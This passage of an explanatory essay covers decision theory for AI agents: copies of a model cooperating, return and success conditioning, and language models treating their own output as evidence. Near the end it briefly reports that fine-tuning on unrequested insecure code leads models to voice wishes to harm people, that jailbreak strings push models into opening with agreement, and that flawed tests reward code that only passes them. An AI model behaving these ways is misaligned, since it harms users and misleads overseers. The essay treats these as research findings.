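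A causal decision theorist could reach the same probability of facing a copy by the same calculation, since the matching rounds are ordinary observations, but she would still defect in the fourth round.

### A grain of truth

The long-run guarantees for these agents require a condition called a grain of truth. In its simplest form, the agent must give positive weight to the universe it is in, including the true description of its own behavior. Its total expected prediction error is then bounded, and its forecasts converge on the truth. For example, if the true universe starts with a weight of one in 1,024, the agent's expected excess log-loss over its whole life is at most 10 bits.

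A model trained only on an expert's record does not meet this condition. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the expert picks the prize 90% of the time. The model then takes the expert's place for a series of new games, but has to guess. If it considers only players who know where the prize is, it will expect a prize 90% of the time forever. If it gives even 1% to the hypothesis that the player is guessing, it can recover. Each frog divides the odds that the player is informed by five, and each prize multiplies them by 1.8. Since half of the guesses find a frog, odds of 99 to 1 typically fall to even after about nine games. Conditioning on its own actions does the model no lasting harm here because its hypotheses include the correct explanation of those actions. In a single game, though, it would still expect a prize with a probability of nearly 90%, when the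 true chance is 50%.

The condition is hard to meet for agents that predict each other. Each agent's best policy depends on its hypotheses about the other. If one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, and the other agent must then revise its hypotheses too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct design, which applies a universal prior to actions and percepts together, and finds it hard to obtain useful guarantees about the sequence of actions. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this agent's behavior being harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so its hypotheses do not include its own universe.

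Meulemans and colleagues resolve the circularity with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the predictions of programs that can themselves consult the device. They prove that suitable oracles exist as mathematical objects, but no computer could implement the resulting agents. All the agents must also use the same oracle, so some of their agreement is assumed. The researchers expect that any practical approximation will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the theory would still hold.

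### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would get more by defecting alone. An embedded equilibrium drops the assumption that the others keep their strategies. All players share a rule about what a change by one would imply about the rest, and no player can gain by changing given this rule. If the rule is that twins always make the same choice, a player who considers defecting must expect the other to defect too, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

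A subjective embedded equilibrium is less strict. Each player may use its own beliefs about what a change would imply, as long as those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens.

The main convergence result concerns games that repeat forever, in which players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Suppose every player has a grain of truth, gives every possible history positive probability, and always chooses the best policy by evidential reasoning. Then, after enough rounds, the players will almost certainly be arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share the same prior over universes, their play comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

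The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the agents with α = 0.05 show. It also leaves a gap, because players can have accurate beliefs about what happens and still know little about what would have happened otherwise. Once both players cooperate in every round, the history fits both the belief "if I defected, the other would too" and the belief "the other would cooperate anyway". Cooperation is the best choice under the first belief, and defection is under the second. Players who hold the first belief never defect, so they never test it.

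The gap is larger when players see only part of what happens or don't know how rewards arise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can be a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs. For instance, an agent might be convinced that any change in its behavior would bring disaster. They warn that treating actions as evidence could make this problem worse, since an agent may avoid an action merely because taking it would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

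They also show that a standard agent can converge on cooperation without evidential reasoning if it initially assigns enough probability to an environment that copies its actions. It then cooperates because it wrongly thinks that its choice causes the other player's, so cooperative behavior alone isn't enough to tell which kind of reasoning produced it.

### From ideal agents to current models

Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as an idealized picture of foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind most current AI systems. Both use a single model to predict actions and percepts in one sequence. Many deployed agents share the same foundation model, so the researchers suggest that agents' awareness of this similarity could help large groups of them coordinate with little communication.

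They also describe a major difference between foundation models and the ideal agent, which starts from an explicit prior and updates it exactly over one unbroken lifetime. Foundation models learn by gradient descent on many separate episodes and then adapt to their context. They say it is an open problem whether this training can approximate the ideal. Their convergence proofs cover specific planning agents and do not extend to language models that reason in text before acting.

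In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small sequence models to predict actions, observations and rewards together. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against simple programs with random strategies. They learned to cooperate, but Weis and colleagues attribute this to mutual extortion. Each agent learns to adapt to its opponent within a game, which lets the opponent pressure it into cooperating. When both apply this pressure, both end up cooperating.

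Two of their results support that explanation over an evidential one. Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't use a joint model of actions and percepts also cooperated. And when the researchers told agents at the start of each game what kind of opponent they faced, cooperation collapsed. If the agents had cooperated because their opponents resembled them, being told that an opponent was another learning agent should not have had this effect.

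Language models can respond to similarity when a prompt mentions it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma with a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was, and sampled each model ten times per score. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that the other player decides separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten samples, and never at 100%.

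Many models treated the score as the probability q that the other player would make the same choice. They usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperation would then be worth 3q and defection would be worth 1 regardless of q, so cooperation would be the better choice once q exceeded 1/3 instead of 5/7. The better choice therefore depends on what a dissimilar player does as well as on the similarity score.

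The models' cooperation also had little connection to actual similarity. Three of them cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. These results show that many models will use evidential reasoning when a prompt suggests it, but not that a model infers anything from an action it has just taken.

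### Which correlations survive a change of actor

This theory appears to contradict Ortega and Braun, who write that "actions do not carry information about the environment". We can reconcile the two positions by asking whether a correlation would persist if a different actor made the choice. In the puzzle with the boxes, the choice correlates with the prize because of what the expert knows, so the correlation disappears when the model takes the expert's place. Two copies of a model behave alike because they share weights, and each copy still has those weights when it acts, so the correlation between them persists.

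In symbols, with θ for the hidden fact, the update should be:

P(θ | h, a) ∝ P(θ | h) × P(a | θ, h, actor)

The last factor is the probability that whoever acted would have chosen *a*. When the model guesses a box, this factor cancels, which gives the Bayesian control rule. For the twin, the factor is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on whether its weights are cooperative or hostile, so it doesn't cancel. A rule that always drops the factor therefore loses the information about the twin.

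Meulemans and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they agree that intervention is the right tool when an outside agent disturbs a system's normal behavior. A model disturbs a system in this way when it replaces the expert who produced its training data.

The test can also count against the evidential view. Suppose a record shows pairs of friends who secretly agreed on a plan before each prisoner's dilemma, so that their choices match 90% of the time. A model trained on the record now plays against a stranger who cooperates half the time whatever the model does. If the model conditions on its own choice, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. It actually earns 1.5 on average, while defecting would have earned 3. The reasoning looks the same as in the twin case, but the correlation came from an agreement the model was not part of.

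Even between true copies, the correlation depends on what the agent already knows about itself. If the agent knows that its weights lead it to cooperate with probability 0.9, and each copy samples independently, the other copy cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does. Ortega and Braun's statistician is in this position, since she knows the distribution she samples from. The agent in the twin example does learn from its action, because it is uncertain about its own weights. If both copies used the same random number, their actions would be correlated even if the agent knew its probability of cooperating.

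On-policy training can therefore teach either answer. The training games might pool two versions of a model, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 10% of the time, with each version playing only against its own copies. A network trained on these games learns that its own cooperation predicts the other player's. If all the games come from the first version, with independent draws, the network learns that its action does not predict the other player's.

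Exact copies are also rarer than the phrase "same model" suggests. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Partial similarity can still matter in everyday work. Suppose two instances of a coding agent each name a new file in a shared folder. After picking a name, each should consider it more likely that the other picked the same one, and check for a clash.

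### The causal decision theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept everything about the file names. In her view, an agent's action may be excellent evidence about its twin, but that evidence is no reason to take the action. When the agent chooses, it can't affect its twin's choice. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. Cooperating to get good news about the twin would be like refusing a helpful drug because patients who take it tend to be sicker.

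This reply weakens the argument from predictive accuracy. After defecting, she can update on her own action and expect that her twin defected too, so her forecasts are as good as anyone's. She only refuses to use that update when ranking her options beforehand. The argument does count against the Bayesian control rule, under which an agent doesn't treat its own action as evidence even after acting. In the twin example, if an agent following this rule cooperated and then bet on whether its twin had too, it would put the probability at 50%, when the right figure is 82%. So Ortega and Braun's claim about belief can be wrong even if causal decision theory is right about choice.

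The evidential theorist's best response is that pairs of twins who reason evidentially earn 3 each, while pairs who reason causally earn 1 each. The causal theorist answers that the defectors never had a chance to earn 3, because each faced a twin who was going to defect, and cooperating would have earned nothing. In her view, the comparison shows that it is better to have weights that lead to cooperation, not that cooperating is the better act for an agent whose weights are already fixed.

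The dispute is much narrower for developers. A developer who chooses the weights for both copies causes both of their actions, so causal decision theory also recommends weights that make an agent cooperate with its exact copies. The theories still disagree about what an agent should do when training has not settled how to treat a copy and the agent must work it out for itself.

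## Whether asking a predictor for success produces successful actions

A pretrained model's forecast of a plan's outcome also assumes that the model's later actions will resemble those in its training data. This assumption matters most when developers use the forecasts to choose actions. In return conditioning, they write a high score into the context, as though the run had already achieved it, and sample the actions that would accompany that score.

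### Putting the score in the context

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) made the method popular with *Decision Transformer*. They rewrote each recorded run as a sequence of triples, each containing a return-to-go, a state and an action. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the run. A transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. At test time, the user sets the first return-to-go to the desired score, and the program subtracts each reward from this target as the model earns it.

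"Decision Transformer" introduces its method with the problem of finding the shortest path through a graph, where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. The training data contain only random walks. Some of these walks take a short route from a given node, and asking the model for the highest score at that node makes it predict the moves in those walks. The model can therefore produce optimal paths without training on expert examples.

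With s for the state and g for the requested score, Bayes' rule gives the resulting policy:

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The model starts from how often the recorded agents took an action, then favours actions that more often led to score g.

Supporters value the simplicity of this approach. Developers can train the model like a language model, and the same network can play at several levels of skill depending on the score they request. Conventional reinforcement learning is often unstable because it trains estimates of future reward on other such estimates, which this approach avoids. On simulated walking robots, where 100 is an expert's score, Chen and colleagues' model averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading conventional method that estimates the future reward of each action. The two were comparable on three of four Atari games.

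The case for the method looks weaker now. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared the Decision Transformer with discarding the low-scoring runs and copying the rest, on tasks that give their reward only at the end. Copying the top tenth of runs did better on seven of nine walking datasets and averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, which took about three times as long to train. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, so the result is stronger evidence that the simpler method is competitive than that it is better.

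Users must also know which score to request. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the target score becomes another setting to tune when the right value is unknown. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of return conditioning. Stitching means joining the good first half of one run to the good second half of another. A conventional method can do this, but return conditioning often cannot because it learns from the scores of whole runs.

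Asking a model for success can produce poor actions for three reasons. The recorded agents may have had information that the model lacks, their high scores may have come from luck, or they may have wasted opportunities that the model would have used well.

### Choosing a goal is also an action

Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action. Unlike a score that somebody earned, a score that a user requests is not evidence about the hidden context, but a model that conditions on the request treats it as evidence.

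The earlier example of the doctor's prescriptions shows the damage. In the record, 54% of patients with the drug recover and 75% without it, although the drug helps everyone. Half the patients got the drug, so among those who recovered the share is:

P(drug | recovery) = (0.5 × 54%) / (0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 75%) = 42%

Conditioning on recovery makes the model prescribe the drug less often than the doctor did, because recovery is evidence of a mild case. The model's patients recover 61.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% if it had copied the doctor's overall prescribing rate and 70% if it had given everyone the drug.

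Conditioning on recovery among the model's own patients corrects the direction of this error. Of these patients, 70% recover with the drug and 55% without it, so each round of conditioning multiplies the odds that the model prescribes the drug by 70/55, or about 1.27. The probability that it prescribes the drug rises from 42% to 48% after one round and to 54% after two.

### High scores that came from luck

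Asking a model for a high score can lead to poor actions even when the model has all the information the recorded agent had. Suppose a safe action always scores 5, while a gamble scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The recorded agent chose each half the time, so it averaged 3. Every score of 10 came from the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will always gamble. It will average 1, and more data would only reinforce its choice to gamble.

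Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove when a model can reliably reach a requested goal, assuming unlimited data. The condition is that learning that a run reached the goal must not change the probability of any chance event in it. With h for the history before a chance event x and g for the goal:

P(x | h, g) = P(x | h)

The gamble violates this condition. Among the runs that scored 10, it succeeded every time it was taken, but its actual chance of success is one in ten.

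They then tested the Decision Transformer in three games of chance. In the first, one action always scores 1, while another scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model asked for a score of 1 takes the second action a third of the time. The second game is Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to play in the rightmost column. Some of the recorded games came from a player who always used that column, so that player's wins depended on the opponent failing to play there. The third is a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum.

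| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the Decision Transformer only 0.2 at Connect Four, so the size of that gap is uncertain. In the game 2048, using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the Decision Transformer's play.

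Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups runs by behaviour and learns these groups so that membership is independent of how chance events turned out. It then labels each run with its group's average score instead of its own. In the gamble example, every gambling run gets the label 1 and every safe run gets the label 5, so asking for the highest label now selects the safe action. The method needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings.

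Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound how far a model can fall short of its target. Let ε be the largest chance that any step has an unexpected result, α the smallest share of recorded runs that reach the target from any starting state, and H the number of steps, each worth at most one point. If the program lowers the target as rewards arrive, then with unlimited data:

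target − average score ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Over 10 steps, if ε is 0.001 and a tenth of the runs reach the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. If only one run in 1,000 reaches the target, the bound rises to about 100 points, which guarantees nothing in a game with a maximum score of 10. The policy is optimal when ε is zero, the record contains runs that reach the best possible score, and the user requests that score, even if the starting state is random.

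In the gamble example, the user could get the best result by asking for 5 instead of 10. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that sometimes no target works. Suppose the recorded agent had two actions, one that wins 90% of the time and one that wins 10% of the time, and it took the better action in only 10% of runs. Wins from each action then make up 9% of all runs, so a model asked to win chooses each action half the time. It wins 50% of the time, which is much better than the recorded agent's 18% but well below the 90% it would get by always choosing the better action.

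*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if "success" is what the user cares about, one exact step of conditioning on it never lowers the success rate. The proof assumes that the recorded agent chose its actions from the same state the model sees, so it does not cover a doctor who acted on different information. It also does not guarantee that the average score won't fall when the model is conditioned on a cutoff such as "scored 10", because the cutoff is only a proxy for a high average.

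Russo also describes a faithful alternative for scores with a known maximum. In the gambling example, each run is marked as a success with probability equal to its score divided by 10. Safe runs then succeed half the time and gambles a tenth of the time, so conditioning on success selects the safe action with probability 5/6 and raises the average score from 3 to 4.33. In a simulated choice among 100 options, however, Russo found that a fairly high cutoff improved the average more than the faithful method did, because it singled out the one reliably good option. Beyond a certain point, higher cutoffs favoured volatile options and made the result worse than the original behaviour.

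Some current robot systems condition on an action's estimated advantage instead of a raw score. The advantage is how much better the action does on average than the usual behaviour in the same state. With the recorded average of 3, the safe action has an advantage of +2 and the gamble −2. The robot-control model *π∗0.6* (2025) learns to estimate advantages and can then train on experience from many sources, including its own attempts and expert interventions. *ROVE* (2026) labels an action as positive if its estimated advantage is in the top 30% and adds the label to the robot's text instruction, and *ALIGN* (2026) continues this line of work. Good estimates of average outcomes remove the bias toward lucky runs, but they require the kind of value estimate that the original method was meant to avoid.

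### Good openings that most players waste

An advantage still measures how well an action works if the usual behaviour follows it, so it does not cure predictor-policy incoherence.

Douglas and colleagues illustrate that problem with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time regardless of the other cards. A player who starts with a diamond and later picks a heart always loses.

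Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. After a first diamond, only one in four goes on to pick two more, so the win rate is 1/4. After a first heart it is 1/2. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond with probability:

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

This is the right forecast for the random players who won. But the model is also conditioned on winning when it picks the second and third cards, and every recorded win that began with a diamond continued with two more. The model will therefore always win if it starts with a diamond. It avoids this opening, the best one, because random players usually fail to follow a diamond with two more.

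The model still does better than the players it learned from, winning 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games compared with their 3/8. This fits Russo's guarantee, which covers improvement over the record but not the best possible play. Moving toward hearts would be sensible for a player who chose the other two cards at random, since starting with a diamond only a third of the time would raise that player's win rate from 3/8 to 5/12.

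Incoherence and the luck problem have different causes. In the gambling example, there are no later actions to mispredict, and the problem is that the user asks for a misleading score. In the card game, the user wants to win and asks for a win, but the model mispredicts its own later actions and so undervalues a plan that it would carry out well.

The card game still involves chance, because the hearts succeed through luck that the model cannot reproduce. If a game has no randomness and the model has learned the record exactly, asking for a win always produces one, since the moves in every recorded win will work again. ESPER's labels would also solve the card game in one step. Asking for an average score of 1 would select only the runs with three diamonds. Advantage labels would not help, because a first diamond has a negative advantage among random players.

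Even when chance plays no part in the outcomes, the right runs may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game in which the best first action leads to a state where a good move scores one point, but the recorded agent makes that move only a tenth of the time. The other first action leads to a state where a good move scores half a point, and the agent makes it half the time. In a game of 20 steps, asking for any whole number of points from 1 to 9 makes the worse first action more likely. Only a target above 10 favors the better one, and fewer than one recorded run in ten billion scores that high. Conventional methods can avoid this problem because they learn the value of each step separately and then combine the steps.

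### Retraining on the model's own wins

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, train on them and repeat. At each round, the odds between two actions change by the ratio of their chances of success:

new odds of a against b = old odds × P(win | s, a) / P(win | s, b)

In the first round, games that started with a diamond won 1/4 of the time and games that started with a heart won 1/2 of the time, so the odds of starting with a diamond fell from 1:1 to 1:2. From then on, the games come from a model that always follows a diamond with two more diamonds. A first diamond therefore wins every time, while a first heart still wins half the time, so each further round doubles these odds.

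| Policy | Probability of a diamond first | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Raising the probability of choosing the diamond above 99% takes eight rounds of training the model on its own wins. The process is slow because the model samples each action in proportion to that action's share of the wins. A planner that compared forecasts based on the model's own games would choose the diamond every time after the first round.

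Training only on successes distorts the forecasts, as it did in the box game. Here it makes a first heart look certain to win. A developer who keeps the losses and labels the outcomes can still condition on winning.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning on success converges to an optimal policy. They assume a finite number of states, actions and steps, and an all-or-nothing reward that depends only on the final state and action. They also assume that the model has access to the state, initially gives every action some probability, and learns each new policy exactly. Their proof works backward from the last decision, where no later action can affect the outcome, so probability gradually shifts to the actions most likely to succeed. Once later decisions are close to optimal, the same shift happens one decision earlier.

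Their proof describes the limit as a best fixed list of actions, which is too simple when the best move depends on how chance events turn out. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove convergence for a broad class of problems that includes such cases, as well as tasks with rewards along the way. They also drop the requirement that the first policy try every action. The process then finds the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took.

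Convergence can be slow when actions have similar success rates. In an example from Russo, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recorded agent chooses each equally often. One round of conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes only 1% of the gap to the better action. It takes 230 rounds for the better action to reach a probability of 99%. For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best result grows no faster than (1/ε)^p. The exponent p depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large, although typical tasks may converge faster than this worst-case bound.

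### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea with a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on victory and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then trained it further on 10,000 of its own games, and did this twice. The scores count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and are averaged over four repetitions of the experiment.

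The measure of incoherence was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's policies with and without conditioning on victory. A coherent model would score zero, because conditioning on victory would not change its play.

| Stage | Score moving first | Divergence moving first | Score moving second | Divergence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all games | 0.7125 | 4.48 | 0.6150 | 6.06 |
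| After one round on its own games | 0.8225 | 4.05 | 0.6775 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 4.63 | 0.6825 | 5.68 |

The scores rose whether the model moved first or second, even though it always moved first in the games it trained on. The divergence fell after one round and then rose again, and when the model moved first, it ended slightly higher than it began. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. Even in the card game, where the divergence can be calculated exactly, it rises from 0.082 to 0.085 bits for the first card before it starts to fall. But the experiment provides little evidence that the scores rose because the model became more coherent.

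Another possible explanation for much of the improvement in the first round is the choice of training data. A move that wins at once ends the game, so it appears in only one game on the list of all possible games. A weaker move that leaves the game open can appear in many, including many eventual wins. If the list counts each game once, a model trained on it and conditioned on victory will choose immediate wins too rarely and misjudge how a random opponent plays. Training on games the model actually played corrects both errors. Starting with a large sample of games between random players would have removed this possible source of improvement.

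### What remains open for language-model agents

Developers already apply forms of success conditioning to language models by sampling many answers, keeping the correct or highly rated ones, and fine-tuning the model on them. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is the special case of this method in which the model takes one small training step and then collects fresh attempts. Models trained this way learn from attempts in which they also took the later actions, so the theory predicts that, on the tasks they train on, they will gradually stop undervaluing plans they can complete.

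How quickly this happens may depend on the length of the plan. In the earlier example, a program rewrite works only if all ten edits are competent. If programmers in the record make each edit competently 80% of the time, the rewrite succeeds 11% of the time. Suppose the alternative is a quick patch that works half the time by luck, and programmers try each equally often. A model conditioned on success will then choose the rewrite 18% of the time. If the model has learned to make every edit correctly, each round of training on its own successes doubles the odds that it chooses the rewrite, so after three rounds it chooses the rewrite more often than the patch. With 20 edits, it chooses the rewrite about 2% of the time at first, and the change takes six rounds.

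Real training departs from the theorems in several ways. Language models learn from limited samples, so a good plan that starts out rare may never appear among the successes. Adding a word to a text has a predictable result, but tools, websites and users respond unpredictably, so an agent can succeed partly by luck. The check may also measure success poorly. If a test sometimes passes broken code, fine-tuning on the passing attempts will favour code that passes the test, even if it doesn't work.

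A user can also prompt for a skilled author instead of a good outcome. In the card game, prompting for a player who always picks diamonds would produce the right opening at once. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect incoherence to matter most when nobody can steer the model toward simulating a competent agent. They suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompting, but they did not test this on full-scale models. A test would need to compare a model's forecast of success after the first step of a long plan with how often the same model then completes the plan.

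## Whether language models take their own output as evidence

In theory, a predictor that reads back its own guess treats the guess as something an author knew. Most experiments with real language models test more broadly how a model's earlier output changes what it does next, and many find large effects. But a model may repeat, defend or build on its own words for several reasons, only some of which involve treating them as evidence.

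### What would count as evidence

In the bridge example, a model picks 1931 from two equally likely dates and then reads it back. To demonstrate self-delusion, an experimenter would have to show that reading it back raises the probability of 1931 about as much as reading the same sentence written by someone who had looked up the date. The model itself must also have had no information about which date was correct.

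A model's earlier answer can be evidence. It is uninformative only if it adds nothing to what the model could still work out. Suppose a model works out a total over several pages, and the program around it deletes the working but keeps the total. The model should rely on that total, since it summarises a calculation no longer in the history.

A rise in the probability a model gives its own answer does not by itself show that the model takes that answer as evidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 maths problems with pictures. The model reasoned and answered, then did so again with its first attempt still in its context. In the second round it gave its answer a probability close to 1, although it had not become more accurate. But the test measured the probability of the answer's exact words, which a tendency to repeat earlier text would raise without changing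 the model's other predictions about the problem.

Some papers use "delusion" more broadly, to mean any falsehood a model states with high confidence. This would include a wrong date the model learned from its training data, even though none of its own actions misled it. An older term, "hallucination snowballing", comes from a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues, who found that after a model makes a false statement, its later text often agrees with that statement. Self-delusion would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to keep text coherent.

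### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total without showing its working.

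They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This turn accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas it would have stayed level if mistakes came at a constant rate.

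The fall in accuracy could be due to the history's growing length or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. They compared accuracy at turn 100, where the histories are about equally long whatever the error rate. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length accounted for some of the fall. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

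Larger models were more accurate over long histories but no better at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added errors.

Self-conditioning is less clearly a case of self-delusion. Suppose the correct total is 40, the total in the history is 57 and the next number is 5. A model that took its earlier total as fact would answer 62. Turn accuracy as defined would count this as correct, so trusting a false total does not lower it. The model's accuracy at looking up and adding the next number does fall, which suggests that the errors changed its forecast of how reliable the next entry would be.

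Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged by hand which failures resembled it, such as those where the agent kept repeating a mistake.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Share of failures that resembled self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | General questions that require tools | About 20% |
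| WebShop | Simulated online shopping | About 33% |
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | About 48% |

These estimates show that the pattern is common but don't identify its cause. Nobody reran the failed attempts with the early mistake corrected, and an agent may repeat a failed action because it has found no better one.

### Evidence about which character is speaking

The hidden context a model infers from its own words may be the kind of author who would write them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Text in the Assistant's turn is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

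The main evidence comes from fine-tuning. Models trained to write code with security flaws that nobody requested begin, in unrelated conversations, to express wishes to harm people. This does not happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, but it implies different things about its author. A malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to add flaws unasked. Both might add them on request, so in that case the likelihoods are similar and roughly cancel from Bayes' rule.

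A language model can also take its own output as evidence within one conversation. Some attacks find a string of text that makes the model open its reply with agreement. Marks and colleagues explain that the model then infers that the Assistant is complying and continues the reply accordingly. They are unsure how much of AI assistants' behaviour their account covers.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, is consistent with the model inferring from the text how careful its author is. Suppose 95% of authors are careful and make a mistake on 1% of steps, while the rest are careless and make one on 30%. A predictor initially assigns a 2.5% probability to a mistake on the next step. After one mistake, the probability that the author is careless rises from 5% to 61%, and the probability of another mistake rises to 19%. About ten correct steps in a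 row would return both probabilities to their starting values. A model that samples from these predictions will make the extra mistakes even if it could have done every step correctly. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe the effect as drift toward "a personality that makes errors".

A model that infers that the author of a text is careless, and then continues it carelessly, makes its inference true. A false belief about when a bridge opened is different, because nothing the model writes can change the date. In the experiments with artificial histories, the model's accuracy at addition fell even though the inserted errors were no evidence of its real skill, since the researchers had written them.

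### The same words from a different source

Another way to study the question is to keep the words fixed and change who appears to have written them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He then measured how often the model reached the right answer and defined the "blind spot" as:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

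A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages and 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error.

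The effect on errors that models make naturally may be much smaller. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which is a lower bound on how many they could have caught.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used fine-tuning datasets, the typical reply contains no word that signals a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Training one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly mathematical and few of the examples were.

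This may be because the models never learned to correct themselves in mid-reply. Or they may have learned that text in the assistant's turn is nearly always right, because careful people and strong models wrote the examples. The second would be a form of self-delusion, in which the model takes the role marker as a sign of a well-informed author even when it wrote the text itself. The success of "Wait" doesn't show which explanation is right, because authors who write it have often just noticed a mistake, so the word itself is evidence against the preceding claim.

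The test also changes the model's task along with the source of the text, since the model continues its own reply in one condition and starts a new reply to somebody else in the other. Tsui therefore limits his conclusion to conversational role rather than authorship. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the many methods for improving self-correction do not explain why generating a token should make a model less able to detect an error in it.

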